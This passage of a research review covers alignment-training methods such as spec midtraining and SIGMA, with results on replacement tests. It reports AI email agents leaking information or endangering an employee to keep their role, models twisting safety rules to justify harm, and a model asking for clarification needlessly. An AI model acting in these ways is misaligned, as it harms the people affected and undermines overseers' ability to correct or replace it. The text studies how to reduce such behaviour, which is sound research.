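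The comparison is also weak evidence about breadth. The advice data differed from the honeypot data in who faces the dilemma, in using ordinary chat instead of work with software tools, and in how the responses were written. Any of these differences could have made the advice data more effective. It may also have covered a wider range of pressures, but the researchers didn't measure this.

The dataset was closer to the test than its format suggests. The researchers began by giving Claude a summary of the behavior that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests, and asking it for relevant principles. They also tried many datasets and presented the one that worked best, so its honeypot score may be slightly inflated. The model's better result on Anthropic's wider assessment is less open to this objection.

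### The same cheeses, two different values

A developer can also teach the reasons before the model sees any examples of the behavior. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) developed such a method in *Model Spec Midtraining*. It has four steps:

1. The developer writes a model spec that includes reasons.
2. A language model writes a large and varied collection of documents discussing the spec.
3. The developer trains a pretrained model on these documents in the same way as in pretraining.
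4. The developer fine-tunes the model on example conversations that show the behavior.

The idea is that the documents teach the model what the spec recommends and why, and the conversations then teach it to act accordingly.

Li and colleagues first tested this with preferences about cheese. Their fine-tuning data stated preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might make these choices because they value affordable things, favor American things, or like those cheeses. These motives are confounded, and more examples of the same kind would not separate them.

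The researchers wrote one spec that attributed the preferences to affordability and another that attributed them to a preference for American culture. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese data. Afterward, the first model's answers favored cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while the second model's answers were more pro-American on economic and cultural questions.

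The documents thus resolved an ambiguity in the examples. The examples still mattered, because models trained on the documents without the cheese data showed the values less strongly. The experiment is a simple demonstration with harmless preferences, and it doesn't show that explanations can override a strong incentive to learn the wrong rule. But it suggests a possible approach for developers who want a model to be honest when nobody is watching and can't stage a convincing unobserved situation. They could at least explain why honesty matters there too.

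### Less fine-tuning data for the same result

Li and colleagues then applied the method to a more serious problem, a version of the replacement test from the previous section. In this version, an AI email agent can leak information or endanger an employee to keep its role. The fine-tuning data contained only single exchanges with a user. In the spec, they explained how fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the thought that the end justifies the means. They also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

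| Training | Misbehavior, Qwen2.5-32B | Misbehavior, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The researchers write that neither stage alone came close to the combination, which is true of Qwen2.5, but fine-tuning with written reasoning alone brought Qwen3 down to 14 percent. The test was also closer to the training than its format suggests, because the spec specifically addressed self-preservation. These results show that reasons taught in chat can carry over to work with tools, but they don't show that reasons carry over to kinds of temptation the spec doesn't cover.

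Li and colleagues tested how much fine-tuning data the documents could replace by varying the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer conversations to reach the same result. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the conversations contained no written reasoning, and 10 times fewer when they did.

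The documents' advantage almost disappeared in one case, when Qwen3 trained on large numbers of conversations with written reasoning. With or without the documents, the model had almost stopped misbehaving, so the test could no longer measure a difference. A harder test might still show one, but a developer who already plans extensive training on reasoning may gain less from the documents. These scaling results come from a single training run at each size.

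The savings also leave out the cost of the documents. A 40-fold reduction from 80,000 conversations would leave 2,000, saving 78,000. The documents would use fewer tokens than they saved only if the average conversation were longer than

41,000,000 / 78,000 ≈ 526 tokens

The break-even length would be greater for smaller fine-tuning sets. The documents may still be worth having if good conversations are harder to produce than good documents, or if one set of documents improves many kinds of later training.

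### More rules or more reasons

Developers also choose between breadth and depth when they write the spec. They can use extra pages to add rules that cover more cases, or to explain the existing rules more fully. Advocates of explanation argue that a model that understands a rule's purpose can work out what to do in cases the rule doesn't cover. Others argue that values are vague and that more explicit rules leave less room for error.

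Li and colleagues tested this with three specs built on the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained the values behind each rule, and the third added subrules instead, making it about as long as the second. The amount of training data was the same for all three. Adding either explanations or subrules reduced misbehavior in the email test.

The researchers also looked at how the models justified themselves. Some models reinterpreted their own safety rules as a reason to do harm, and explanations reduced this more than subrules did:

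| Spec | Rules misused to justify harm, Qwen2.5 | Rules misused to justify harm, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules only | 20% | 6% |
| With subrules | 12% | 2% |
| With explanations | 2% | 0% |

We would expect this if teaching a model the purpose of a rule makes it less likely to apply the rule in ways that defeat that purpose. But the result covers only one kind of bad reasoning, and the rates for Qwen3 were low to begin with.

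Zhang and colleagues adapted two of these specs for SIGMA, the method from the previous section in which a model writes its own alignment training. They used no midtraining and varied which spec the model consulted while writing its training responses. The versions with subrules and with explanations worked about equally well. A version with only the principles' titles reduced misbehavior less.

Zhang and colleagues take the weaker result for titles as evidence that detailed explanations help. But the titles-only version had no detail at all, and subrules seem to have supplied detail just as well as explanations did. A safer interpretation is that a model needs more detail than a list of principles gives, and that either reasons or specific rules can supply it. Neither team reports testing situations that the subrules clearly failed to cover, where explanations should have their biggest advantage.

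The subjects the spec covers also matter. In SIGMA, a spec with only safety principles reduced misbehavior the most, but the model's score on harmless tasks with software tools fell from 76.6 to 66.8. Adding a chapter on helpfulness avoided most of that loss.

### Knowing a principle and acting on it

Students in Catrambone and Holyoak's experiments often knew the right principle but failed to use it. Researchers at Google DeepMind found something similar when they adapted Anthropic's methods to Gemini 3 Flash. They trained the model on documents describing a set of good traits, on example chats where the assistant shows those traits, or on both. Their early document-trained models got better at listing the traits before they reliably showed them in conversation.

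With later versions of the data, the documents improved behavior on most of four tests that differed from the training, including long conversations and tool use, and the chat examples improved it on all four. The team had already spent many weeks on documents that gave no benefit and often damaged the model's other abilities. Other developers may therefore find it hard to reproduce Anthropic's success with this kind of training.

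Whether a model applies what it has learned can also depend on whether it reasons before responding. When Zhang and colleagues switched off their trained model's usual written reasoning, its rate of unethical actions in the face of replacement rose from 3.8 to 38.4 percent. The original model's rate without reasoning was 84.0 percent, so more than half of the improvement remained. On the test of harmful tool use, however, the trained model did less harm without reasoning and also completed fewer harmless tasks.

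Later training can also weaken what a model has learned. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that document training lost its advantage after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning. In OpenAI's midtraining study, the effects of documents about misbehaving AIs tended to disappear after training in reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of documents about Claude's constitution lasted through reinforcement learning, but they tested this only with the harmlessness training mentioned earlier. A developer who teaches reasons early may need to keep including them in later stages.

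Explaining a trait does not remove the need for varied examples of it. The Google DeepMind team wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and wrote examples of it doing so. Each example was sensible, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?" Every situation in the data called for clarification, so the examples fit "always ask" as well as "ask when the request is unclear". The document that eventually worked best for the team also explained how to weigh the traits against each other and when not to follow them, though the researchers did not test whether those explanations caused the improvement.
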